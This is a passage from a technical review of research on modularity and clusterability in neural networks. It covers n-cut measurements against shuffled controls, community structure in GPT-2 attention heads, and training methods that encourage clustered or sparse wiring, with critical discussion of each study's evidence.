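In one task, each image showed two digits side by side, squeezed to fit the usual 28 by 28 pixels, and the correct answer was their sum modulo 10, so 7 and 8 gave 5. A network could process the two digits with separate neurons and combine the results at the end. In the control task, both digits belonged to the same class, which was also the answer. After pruning, the networks that had to add had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and the control networks had 8.92 against 9.04, as predicted. With Fashion-MNIST pictures in place of digits, however, the gap to the shuffles was nearly the same in both tasks (0.41 and 0.35), and the control networks had the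 lower n-cut, 8.45 against 8.64.

The control also differs from the adding task in more than one way. When both halves show the same class, the network can classify the input from either half alone, so it may use only one half or use both redundantly. Accuracy was 94–95% on the Fashion-MNIST control and 72% on the adding task.

For the small CNNs, the two pictures had to go into separate input channels, because a convolutional filter scans the whole image and would treat left and right alike. The adding networks were again slightly more clusterable than the controls, but only four of the 20 measurements were lower than those of all the corresponding shuffled networks.

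A regression task gave the clearest support. The network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to output all 512 polynomials that can be formed by summing any of the nine products $x^ay^b$ with exponents 0, 1 or 2. Each non-constant product appears in 256 of the polynomials, so it is efficient to compute it once and reuse it. Pruned networks had an average n-cut of 8.01 against 9.30 for their shuffles, so 67% of the weight left a cluster instead of 78%. An L1 penalty lowered the n-cut to 6.67, against 8.47 for the shuffles, without the trouble it caused on MNIST, though the error on new inputs was about eight times as large. Every pruned network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. This fits the idea of separate computations, but finding out whether any cluster computes $x^2$ or $xy$ would require looking inside the clusters.

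Mixed datasets gave the idea less support. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with images of vertical white lines, labelled by the number of lines. If regions of a network specialised in types of input, a network trained on both kinds should be more clusterable than one trained on either alone. Instead, the mixture fell between the two, with an average n-cut of 7.96, against 8.88 for digits alone and 7.36 for lines alone. The mixture's average n-cut was 8.26 when digits and lines had separate answer classes, which ought to help specialisation. The networks with dropout showed the same ordering, but they counted lines poorly, with a test accuracy of 30% on lines alone, and Filan and colleagues doubt how far these results generalise.

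The experiments with random labels point to a different cause. Networks that could not learn their random images were no more clusterable than their shuffles, even after 1,000 epochs instead of 20. Filan and colleagues then made the task learnable by cutting the dataset from 60,000 images to 3,000. All ten networks without dropout memorised the labels perfectly. Their n-cut after pruning was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, and all ten were more clusterable than every shuffle. With dropout, only some of the networks memorised the images, average training accuracy was 21%, and six out of ten were more clusterable than every shuffle.

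Clusterability therefore appeared when networks fit the data, but not when their weights were updated without learning anything. The gap between trained and shuffled networks was larger for networks that memorised random images with random labels (0.41) than for ordinary MNIST networks (0.30). Random data has no natural parts, so this result weakens the case that clusters reflect the natural parts of a problem. Pixels that are always black cannot explain the result, since every pixel in these images varied. Different groups of neurons may memorise different images, but this kind of division of labour would not help an analyst much.

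In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) calls the results on which datasets induce clusterability ambiguous and adds that no simple theory predicts them. That seems right, since the polynomial task fits the hypothesis of parallel computation but the mixed datasets contradict it. The memorisation result suggests that the hypothesis isn't needed to explain why trained networks are clusterable at all.

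### From "surprisingly modular" to "clusterability"

Filan and his co-authors posted the study in March 2020 as *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*. A later version added "Pruned" to the start of the title, which limited the claim to pruned networks, where the evidence supported it. In March 2021 they replaced that version with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which also covers convolutional networks.

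The last change matters most, because the experiments measure only wiring. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* defines a module as a set of neurons with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. The 2021 paper calls this property "clusterable", describes it as a graph-theoretic analogue of modularity, and says only that the results give "hope that networks are also in some sense modular". Filan's dissertation makes a sharper distinction. It defines modularity as requiring both structural separation and functional specialisation, so an n-cut can establish at most the structural part.

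Papers still use "clusterability" in different senses. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha and colleagues, 2024) reports finding pretrained models "highly unclusterable", which is compatible with the earlier results. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes clusterability as splitting a model into disjoint clusters that an analyst can study independently. A network in which 74% of each cluster's weight goes to other clusters falls far short of that standard, even if it scores better than every shuffled version of itself.

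### Wiring in transformers and language models

The 2021 experiments by Filan and colleagues covered only image classifiers. Language models still lack an equivalent set of measurements, with several architectures, repeated training runs and shuffled controls. The closest is Wang's graph of GPT-2 small, built from the model's weights with attention heads as nodes.

Wang's selection of exceptional connections left 717 links among 133 of the 144 heads. The Louvain algorithm divided those heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19, with a Q of 0.283. Across ten random seeds, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and nine of the ten partitions had five communities.

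A Q of 0.283 is about what a random graph would give. Guimerà and co-authors, who showed in 2004 that random graphs can have a high Q, also derived an approximation for the highest Q of a random graph with $N$ nodes and average degree $\bar d$:

$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt N}\right)\left(\frac{2}{\bar d}\right)^{2/3}$$

With 133 nodes and an average degree of 10.8, the formula gives 0.27. The comparison is this reference's own and is rough, because Wang's links have weights from 1 to 3 and the formula assumes equally weighted links placed at random. Still, the value of Q alone gives little reason to think that GPT-2's heads form separate groups.

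Better evidence comes from which heads are grouped together. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predicts whatever followed it. GPT-2 small has five heads that Wang counts as induction heads, and all five fell into the same community with every seed. If heads were assigned at random to the five communities, keeping their sizes fixed, this would happen in about one in 440 partitions. Two heads known for copying a person's name to the end of a sentence also joined them every time, though a third head with that function never did. The grouping of heads with a known shared function is notable because Wang built the graph without running the model on any text. But the community contains at least 19 heads, so membership is weak evidence of what an unfamiliar head does.

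*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) also reports modules in the weights of a language model whose architecture differs from the standard transformer. Products of the model's parameter matrices give the strength of the connection from each neuron to every other, and the paper finds that a graph with positive modularity emerges from these connections during training. Keeping only the strongest connections among 8,192 neurons left 46,820 edges. A few neurons had very many of these edges, while most had few. Judging from a drawing of the graph, it may have a dense core and a looser periphery.

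A positive Q is weak evidence of modularity, since the same approximation gives a maximum of about 0.31 for a random graph with as many neurons and edges. A core with a periphery also differs from a set of modules, because the periphery communicates through the core. The finding shows that training puts structure into this model's weights, but it leaves open whether that structure would let anyone separate the model into parts.

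### Groups found from activity

Most recent work on modules in language models measures activity instead of the connections between neurons. It counts neurons as related when they respond to, or are important for processing, the same text. Two neurons can be related in this way without being connected, for instance because both receive the same signal.

Liu tested whether the neurons that matter most for rare words form modules. He switched off neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M one at a time and picked out the 15 to 20 with an unusually large effect on rare words. He correlated their activations over 1,000 contexts, dropped correlations weaker than 0.1, and searched for the partition with the highest signed Q. In GPT-2 XL the two groups he examined scored 0.11 and 0.07, compared with 0.09 for random groups of the same size. In Pythia they scored 0.05 and 0.03, compared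 with 0.04.

These numbers are a weak test of the claim that rare-word neurons are not modular. Liu built a separate graph for each group, so Q measures whether the group divides into smaller groups. If all 20 neurons always fired together and formed one perfect module, the best partition would put them in a single cluster, which has a Q of 0. Testing whether the group is separate from the rest of the layer would require a graph of the whole layer.

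For each of 64 sub-layers, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) correlates the activity of 4,096 units over 1,000 samples, keeps each unit's 20 strongest correlations, and finds communities with the Leiden algorithm. It then takes the sub-layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, and sums it by community to see which communities influence which. The communities are still defined by activity, not by the Jacobian. If the units are the coordinates of the residual stream, the communities also depend on a choice of axes that the model's computation does not fix.

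Shilov and colleagues built their communities from neuron importance, which they estimated from gradients, so an edge means that two neurons matter for the same predictions. As a check, they compared their 40 top-ranked neurons on arithmetic prompts with those another team had identified by a different method, and recovered between 61% and 93% of the other team's neurons. They also found that some neurons were among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts. These neurons are not specific to any one task, so methods that must assign every neuron to exactly one group cannot place them well.

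Other studies test directly whether different tasks use different neurons, without analysing the network as a graph. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) counts a model as modular if the components for different functions are separable and each set sits close together in the network. This second requirement is the nearest these studies come to a claim about structure, but it concerns position, and neighbouring neurons in a transformer layer have no special connection to each other.

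Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, found that neurons mostly specialise in one function, and were able to group them into modules by function. The grouping stabilised early in pre-training, before individual neurons' functions did. If that holds for larger models, researchers could look for functional modules long before training ends, though they might still need to measure the wiring separately at each stage.

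## Networks trained under connectivity constraints

After ordinary training, most of a dense network's connection weight runs between clusters, so some researchers have changed the training to make connections form groups. One approach adds a term to the loss that rewards a clusterable weight graph. Others penalize long connections or forbid most connections, and let any groups emerge on their own. The methods differ in how much they reduce accuracy and in how informative a good clusterability score is, since a network can score well simply because it was trained to.

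### Penalising the eigenvalues

Small eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are associated with well-separated clusters, so Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss, with a weight of 0.1.

Gradient descent then needs the derivative of each eigenvalue with respect to each weight. Let $u$ be the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda$, scaled so that $\sum_i d_iu_i^2 = 1$. For the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, the derivative works out as

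$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (u_i - u_j)^2 - \lambda\,(u_i^2 + u_j^2)$$

If the two neurons have very different values in the eigenvector, they belong to different clusters. The first term then dominates, and the penalty weakens the edge. If the values are equal, only the negative term remains, and the penalty strengthens the edge. In the six-neuron network with two streams, where $\lambda_2 = 0.2$, the derivative is 0.45 for an edge between the streams and −0.05 for an edge within one, so the penalty weakens each edge between streams nine times as fast as it strengthens each edge within a stream.

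The test network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and was trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Filan and colleagues chose this small size because the eigenvalue computation was slow, though in a footnote they attribute most of the slowness to a coding problem they noticed too late to fix. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, and scored all of them with 12 clusters, before and after pruning.

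| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut | Share leaving | N-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 83.5% | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 74.4% | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 59.3% | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 45.9% | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy and lowered the n-cut by about one point. But it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies by nearly two, so the penalised networks were harder to divide than random arrangements of their own weights. Filan and colleagues describe the penalised networks as more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms. This is true of the pruned networks, but the unpruned ones were more clusterable only in absolute terms.

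Shuffling keeps the set of weights in each layer, so the fall in the shuffled scores means that the penalty changed the sizes of the weights. This may have reduced the weight cut when the network is split by depth. The neuron rescaling that Filan and colleagues applied during training holds the L2 norm of the incoming weights and bias at $\sqrt{2}$, but it doesn't fix the sum of the absolute weights, which the weight graph uses. Ignoring the bias, a neuron with 64 equal incoming weights has a sum of 11.3, while a neuron with a single non-zero weight has a sum of 1.4. If training concentrates the weights of one middle layer on fewer connections, the layer's total absolute weight falls, so splitting the network there cuts less weight. Shuffling doesn't change that total. Alternatively, more unequal weights may produce more small detached groups when shuffled. The layers and sizes of the clusters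 would show which explanation is right, if either is.

The result looks better with pruning. The penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies. The n-cut of the shuffled copies also fell, from 7.43 to 6.31, so roughly 70% of the improvement came from the sizes of the weights and the rest from their arrangement. The error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, an increase of more than half on an easy task, though Filan and colleagues call the 3.8-point loss of accuracy small.

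### Starting from clusterable weights

Filan and colleagues' second method changes only the initial weights. After an ordinary random initialisation, it randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags. It then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by a factor $\beta$ below 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by $1 + (1-\beta)(c-1)$, which keeps the average absolute weight the same. Training then proceeds as usual, without a penalty or eigenvalue computation.

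For MLPs they used ten tags and $\beta = 0.6$, which multiplies weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights by 0.6. Pairs with the same tag are only a tenth of all pairs, but they start with 46% of the weight between two hidden layers. The table compares pruned networks initialized this way with the ordinary pruned networks.

| Network and dataset | Initialisation | N-cut | N-cut, shuffled | Test accuracy |
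|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Ordinary | 8.88 | 9.18 | 98.4% |
| MLP, MNIST | Clusterable | 5.75 | 9.20 | 98.3% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 8.69 | 9.03 | 89.4% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Clusterable | 6.27 | 9.07 | 89.3% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Ordinary | 10.46 | 10.03 | 99.3% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Clusterable | 10.15 | 10.00 | 99.3% |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 10.38 | 10.06 | 92.2% |
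| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Clusterable | 10.36 | 10.03 | 92.3% |

The MLP results are the largest effect that Filan and colleagues obtained with any method, and they came with almost no loss of accuracy. On MNIST, 48% of the average cluster's weight was on connections to neurons outside the cluster, compared with 74% for ordinary pruned networks. The shuffled scores are nearly the same for both initialisations, so the gain comes from the arrangement of the weights rather than their sizes. This makes the result cleaner than the one from the eigenvalue penalty.

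Pruning strengthened the effect, lowering the n-cut on MNIST from 8.72 to 5.75. This is probably because pruning removes the smallest weights, and the initialisation made most of the weights between tags small. If so, the final clusters largely follow the tags, which the method assigned at random before training.

The method hardly worked in small CNNs. Before pruning, all ten networks beat their shuffles, but by only about 0.1, and after pruning none did. None of the larger VGG networks beat all their shuffles at either stage. Filan and colleagues conclude that they failed to make CNNs clusterable. However, they used $\beta = 0.8$ for the CNNs, which initially puts only 28% of the weight inside the tags instead of 46%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the weaker setting.

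### Placing the neurons in space

In a brain, longer connections between neurons use more material and energy. In an MLP, a neuron's position within its layer doesn't matter, because swapping two neurons along with their weights changes neither the network's function nor the usual penalties. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this difference is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), makes the training penalty depend on neurons' positions.

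They spread the neurons of each layer evenly along a line of width $A$ and stack the layers at a distance $y_*$ from each other. The length $d$ of a connection is its sideways distance plus $y_*$, and the loss becomes

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \left(\sum d\,|w| + \sum y_*|b|\right)$$

where the first sum runs over all weights $w$ and the second over all biases $b$. With $A = 0$ every connection has the same length, and this is the ordinary L1 penalty. In their experiments on formulas, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1, so a connection from one edge of the network to the other cost about 21 times as much per unit of weight as one straight ahead.

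Gradient descent alone tends to get stuck with long connections, because moving a neuron's function to a better position would mean dismantling it first. Every 200 steps, the algorithm therefore takes the neurons with the most total weight and swaps each with the neuron in its layer that shortens the wiring most, if any does. A swap changes only the neurons' positions, so the network's predictions stay the same.

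On a small task, one network trained to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$, which share no inputs, split into two parallel parts, each connected only to the inputs to one of the functions. Another small network learned the distance formula $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$ and had a single active neuron in one layer, whose activation closely tracked the sum under the square root.

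Classification accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST and stayed at 100% on three other tasks. On the regression tasks, the loss rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 11. Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance modest, which is fair for the absolute errors, since the losses remained below 0.01.

They judged modularity by eye, from drawings of the networks, and gave no Q or n-cut. The drawings show each weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size, so many weak connections would be invisible. This is acceptable where two parts have no visible connections, but it is a problem for intermediate cases. A score would not settle those either, because a length penalty favours short connections whether or not the network has modules. Suppose that each layer has 100 neurons and that each neuron connects only to the three nearest in the next layer. This network has no modules,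 because its connectivity follows the same pattern throughout. Yet dividing it into ten vertical strips cuts only 18 of the 298 connections between two layers, or 6%, whereas about 90% would run between strips if the same connections were arranged at random. A low n-cut after this kind of training may therefore reflect only locality.

Separate parts of a network's wiring do not always have separate functions. In one experiment, a network trained to add two numbers modulo 59 formed three separate trees of connections, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues liken this to majority voting, in which all three trees contribute evidence for the same answer.

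The trees also differed visibly between random seeds, though there were usually an odd number of them. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights left the trees mostly in the same places but rearranged the connections near the output. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works at larger scale.

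### Does a length penalty make circuits easier to find?

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether automatic methods for finding circuits work better on networks trained with BIMT. He trained MNIST perceptrons with no penalty, with an L1 penalty, with L1 and the length penalty, with L1 and exchanges, and with all three, which is BIMT.

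To find a circuit for detecting closed loops, he used pairs of similar digits, such as an 8, which has loops, and a 3, which doesn't. Activation patching runs the network on the 3 but replaces one neuron's activation with its value for the 8. If this moves the output scores (logits) closer to those for the 8, the neuron matters for the difference between the digits. The neurons with the largest effect in each layer form the circuit. He did the same for straight lines with pairs such as 4 and 9. In the table, a low logit difference means that the circuit's output is close to the target, and the last two columns give the share of connections in the circuit.

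| Training | Logit difference, loops | Logit difference, lines | Connections, loops | Connections, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| L1 and length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| L1 and exchanges | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% | 13.7% |

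Nainani concludes that BIMT beats the alternatives on every measure, but the evidence for the circuits' quality is weaker. For straight lines, the difference between BIMT and L1 alone is well within the uncertainty. For loops the difference is larger, but the circuits themselves classified 97.0% and 96.1% of the digits correctly, a small gap. The uncertainties come from resampling images, and he seems to have trained one network per method, so they leave out the variation between training runs. That variation could be large, given how sensitive the wiring was in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

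The circuits are smaller partly because the whole network is sparser, and BIMT produces the sparsest network. The unpenalised network's circuits contained the same share of connections for both tasks, as one would expect if every circuit has a fixed number of neurons. In that case, a circuit's share of connections mostly reflects the sparsity of the whole network. The penalties also shrink the weights, which can lower the logit difference without making the circuit any better.

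Finding the circuits took about 2% less time with BIMT than without any penalty (93.8 seconds against 95.4 for loops). That is a small gain for a method whose exchanges increased training memory by about half and training time considerably. Nainani warns that forcing a network to use few connections might make each neuron serve several unrelated purposes, in which case a small circuit would be no easier to understand.

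### A loss for clusters chosen in advance

Golechha and colleagues avoid the search for clusters altogether. They assign the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix $W$ to $k$ groups before training and measure clusterability as the fraction of squared weight that stays inside the groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

A matrix with no weights between groups has $C = 1$, and a matrix of equal weights with four equal groups has $C = 0.25$. The training loss includes a term, with a coefficient of 40, that decreases as $C$ rises. Assigning hidden neurons to groups arbitrarily does little harm, since they are interchangeable at the start and any of them can learn any function.

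This measure avoids several problems of the n-cut. Every group includes neurons from both layers, so a cut by depth cannot lower the score, and the groups have fixed sizes, so small detached clusters cannot form. But squaring the weights raises the score. In the six-neuron network, where 10% of the absolute weight crosses between the streams, $C$ is 0.988, which could be misread as only about 1% crossing. A network trained to a high $C$ can still have many small connections between its groups that together may carry a lot of information.

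The experiments cover CNNs trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, small transformers trained on modular addition, and language models. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues pruned a clustered and an unclustered model to the smallest circuit they could find. The unclustered circuits had 61% more parameters on average, ranging from 33% more for aeroplanes to 90% more for dogs. On MNIST the average difference was about 38%. They report no loss of overall performance on the models and tasks they tried, and leave a proper study of the trade-off between clusterability and performance to future work.

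It is less clear what the groups do, and the paper's account of this changed. In 2024, Golechha, Cope and Schoots reported that an early form of the method produced clusters with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The February 2025 abstract repeats the claim for a wider set of models. A later abstract by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, which adds experiments on the language model Gemma, reports that the clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization" but do form smaller circuits. It also drops the promise of more interpretable networks and presents the study as a guide to what to expect from clustered models.

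The two findings in the later abstract are consistent with each other. With four groups and a $C$ near 1, three quarters of the possible connections in a layer carry almost no weight, so any circuit in that layer has far fewer connections to use. The penalty alone therefore makes circuits smaller, even if the groups don't specialise.

Results in the February 2025 version already pointed the same way. The transformers trained on modular addition appeared to use the same algorithm, based on Fourier components of the numbers, with or without clusters. For a language model, Golechha and colleagues took examples that the model got right and left only one of four modules switched on at a time. About 30% of the examples needed all four modules in an unclustered model trained on the same data, compared with about 1% in the clustered model, where most needed one or two. The researchers present this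 as evidence that modules work independently. But all four modules were about equally useful, as they would also be if they largely duplicated each other, which is nearly the opposite of a division of labour.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect simpler networks, but the argument contains a counting error. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same neurons are active. Golechha and colleagues add up the on-off patterns of the individual modules and conclude that a layer with separate modules has fewer such regions. The numbers should be multiplied, because any pattern in one module can occur with any pattern in another. For example, two modules with two inputs and two neurons each have four patterns apiece and 16 together, which is as many as four neurons can have in a fully connected layer. The upper limit is therefore the same in both cases,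 and the claim of simplicity depends on the measured circuit sizes.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted connections more than any of these methods do, without using groups in the loss. In their transformers, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels or using more neurons for it than necessary.

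To test the effect, they compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. For each model, they found the smallest circuit that could perform a task at a given level of loss, then averaged the circuit sizes over tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every level of loss. The two models have the same pretraining loss, so the sparse model's circuits are not smaller merely because it is worse at predicting text. The comparison does not account for other drawbacks of sparsity, such as the larger model or additional training computation that may be needed to reach that loss.

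The factor of 16 in circuit size is much larger than the 1.4 to 1.6 reported by Golechha and colleagues, though the circuit-finding methods differ. However, a network can have small circuits without having clusters. Most of the string-closing circuit's connections lead elsewhere in the network, so an algorithm that sorts neurons by wiring is unlikely to group the circuit's components together. If many small circuits share neurons and channels, the network as a whole can remain hard to divide.

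These models would suit measurements of clusterability better than ordinary transformers do, because their training singles out one basis for the residual stream. A change of basis that mixed the channels would turn most of the zero weights into non-zero ones. A researcher could therefore take channels, neurons and attention heads as nodes and compute the n-cut or Q directly.

Guimerà and co-authors' approximation implies that a random graph with 10,000 nodes and four edges per node has a partition with a modularity Q of about 0.6, so a score of that size in a very sparse transformer would be unremarkable. The appropriate comparison would be with shuffled networks that keep the same number of connections at every node, since a few channels may have many more than the rest.

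### Penalties derived from noise

One step of algebra shows how noise in neurons, the starting point of *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, acts as a penalty on wiring. Suppose that the activity $h_j$ of a neuron carries independent noise with variance $c\,h_j^{\alpha}$. The noise that reaches neuron $i$ in the next layer then has variance

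$$c\sum_j w_{ij}^2\,h_j^{\alpha}$$

Every connection therefore adds noise that is proportional to its squared weight and also depends on the sender's activity. If $\alpha$ is 0, the noise does not vary with activity, and the resulting penalty has the same form as an ordinary L2 penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1, the variance is proportional to the activity, as in the Poisson model of firing neurons. A connection from a neuron that is irrelevant to the receiver adds noise but no useful signal, so training favors removing it.

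In the 2025 study, modularity rose with $\alpha$ except in a purely linear network. The exception makes sense because, without a nonlinearity, one layer can mix quantities across neurons and the next can undo the mixing, so fewer constraints tie a quantity to particular neurons.

A penalty of this kind depends on the data as well as the weights. It does not affect the weights from pixels that are always black, but the n-cut of the weight graph still counts them. Before scoring such a network, it would make sense to multiply each weight by the typical activity of the unit it comes from, or to remove inputs that never vary.

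### When training has optimised the score

If a network trained in the ordinary way scores below all its shuffles, that is evidence that learning the task arranged the weights into groups. Scoring below all the shuffles is much less surprising for a network trained with a clusterability penalty, because the penalty acts directly on the arrangement of the weights. A low score for such a network shows at least that the optimiser worked.

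The score still shows that clusterable networks exist at a given level of accuracy. An MLP that classifies 98.3% of MNIST digits correctly with an n-cut of 5.75 shows that the task doesn't require the less clusterable wiring that ordinary training produces. An engineer who wants separable wiring can therefore get some of it with little loss of accuracy, at least in small perceptrons.

High clusterability in a network trained under a connectivity constraint doesn't show that its groups correspond to parts of the task. The clusterable initialisation tags neurons at random, and in the method of Golechha and colleagues the experimenter picks the groups. Both methods would produce groups on a task that has no parts, if the network is large enough to fit the data within them. Even without a penalty, Filan and colleagues' networks became more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights when they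 memorised random labels.

A score that training did not optimise is a better check of modularity. Filan and colleagues penalised eigenvalues during training but evaluated the networks by comparing their n-cuts with those of shuffled versions. This showed that, in the unpruned networks, the sizes of the weights had changed more than their arrangement. For a network trained on squared weights, the weight between modules should be reported using absolute values. A network trained on wiring length should be compared with a control that has local connections but no modules.

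Applying the same penalty to different tasks would also help. Clune and colleagues' connection cost, for example, raised Q more on the left-and-right problem than on the one without natural parts. Each score mostly reflects the penalty, but the difference between them is evidence about the tasks. The loss in accuracy can be compared in the same way. If reaching a $C$ of 0.95 lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on a task with two independent halves and by several points on one without, then the first task is easier to divide. This comparison requires the full curve of accuracy against clusterability for each task, a trade-off that Golechha and colleagues left to future work.

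## Modules defined by what the parts do

Researchers can also look for modules without using the wiring, by measuring what each part of a network responds to or what the network can no longer do when that part is removed. Some methods sort whole neurons into groups, others select individual weights, and the finest-grained select directions in the joint activity of many neurons. Only sorting neurons yields a strict partition, with each neuron in exactly one group. A weight can matter to several tasks or to none, so groups of weights can overlap or leave out most of the network.

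### Clustering neurons by their correlations

*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each hidden neuron by a list of correlations between its activation and each of the network's inputs and outputs. The correlations are computed by running the dataset through the trained network. For a digit classifier with 14-by-14-pixel images, the list has 206 entries, 196 for the input pixels and 10 for the output classes. Two neurons with opposite lists count as having the same role, since a later layer can undo the difference by flipping the sign of a weight. An algorithm therefore flips the signs of the lists until they line up as well as possible.

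Ward's method then groups the neurons. It starts with every neuron in its own cluster and keeps merging the pair of clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters of $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons with average lists $m_1$ and $m_2$, the added spread is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2$$

The resulting tree contains a partition for every possible number of clusters, so nobody has to choose the number beforehand. Each cluster's average list describes its role.

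In the digit classifier, one of the four largest clusters responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7. Its activity rose with the output for 6 and fell with the output for 7. Other clusters were harder to interpret. One depended on the region where a 9 would be, but its main correlation was with the output for 2. In a network that predicted the prices of taro, radishes and carrots from the previous 36 months, the three largest clusters had similar correlations with the outputs but used different inputs. One responded to prices from one month and one, two and three years earlier, while another used nearly all months about equally.

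Watanabe calls these correlations "effects", which is too strong. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on any output, but it can still correlate with the output for 6 if the same pixels drive both. Testing whether a cluster matters requires switching it off. Watanabe also concedes that no criterion can pick the best clustering, because nobody has a formula for interpretability.

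The input entries also outnumber the output entries by about 20 to 1 in the digit network, and by 36 to 1 in the price network if each month supplies all three prices. The clusters may therefore reflect what neurons respond to more than what the network uses them for.

### Similar inputs, different uses

That imbalance matters because grouping neurons by what drives them can give a very different answer from grouping them by what they drive. *Clustering units in neural networks* compares the two. An upstream measure calls two neurons similar if changes in the input affect them in the same way, and a downstream measure calls them similar if they affect the output in the same way. With $h_i$ for the activity of neuron $i$, $x_d$ for the inputs, $y_o$ for the outputs, and $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for the average over the dataset, one measure of each type is

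$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \left|\left\langle \sum_d \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_d}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_d}\right\rangle\right|, \qquad S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \left|\left\langle \sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right\rangle\right|$$

The study adds a second upstream measure, the absolute covariance of the two activations, and a second downstream measure, the second derivative of the loss with respect to both activations. This derivative is large when the effect of changing one neuron depends on the value of the other. Each measure also has a normalised version, making eight in all. For each hidden layer, the study treats the similarities as edge strengths and searches for the partition with the highest Q.

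Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about the clusters, as did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This can happen, for example, in a network that computes $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Hidden neurons 1 and 2 each copy $x_1$, and neurons 3 and 4 each copy $x_2$. Neurons 1 and 3 feed the sum, and neurons 2 and 4 feed the difference. The upstream measure groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the downstream measure groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both groupings have a Q of 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

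Lesions support grouping the neurons either by input or by output. Switching off neurons 1 and 3 destroys the sum but leaves the difference intact, and switching off neurons 1 and 2 removes $x_1$ from both outputs but leaves $x_2$. The weight graph doesn't favor either grouping. It is a ring of eight nodes, and the best split into halves can follow the inputs or the outputs, with an n-cut of 0.5 in each case. The network's "functional modules" therefore depend on whether function means reading the inputs or producing the outputs.

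The other main finding is that dropout raised Q greatly, while other forms of regularisation had smaller effects. Filan and colleagues likewise found that dropout tripled the gap between pruned digit classifiers and their shuffled versions. One possible reason is that dropout makes it useful to keep copies of a quantity in several neurons. These copies are similar by any measure, so the high Q could partly come from redundancy rather than a division of labour.

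Measures that compare neurons in pairs also miss some relationships among larger groups. If two neurons each switch on and off at random and a third is on exactly when they differ, every pair is uncorrelated, yet any two determine the third. The study mentions such cases as a possible limitation.

### Learned masks over the weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for modules among the weights because the weights do the computing, while a neuron can serve merely as a wire. Two computations may pass through the same neuron and still use different weights.

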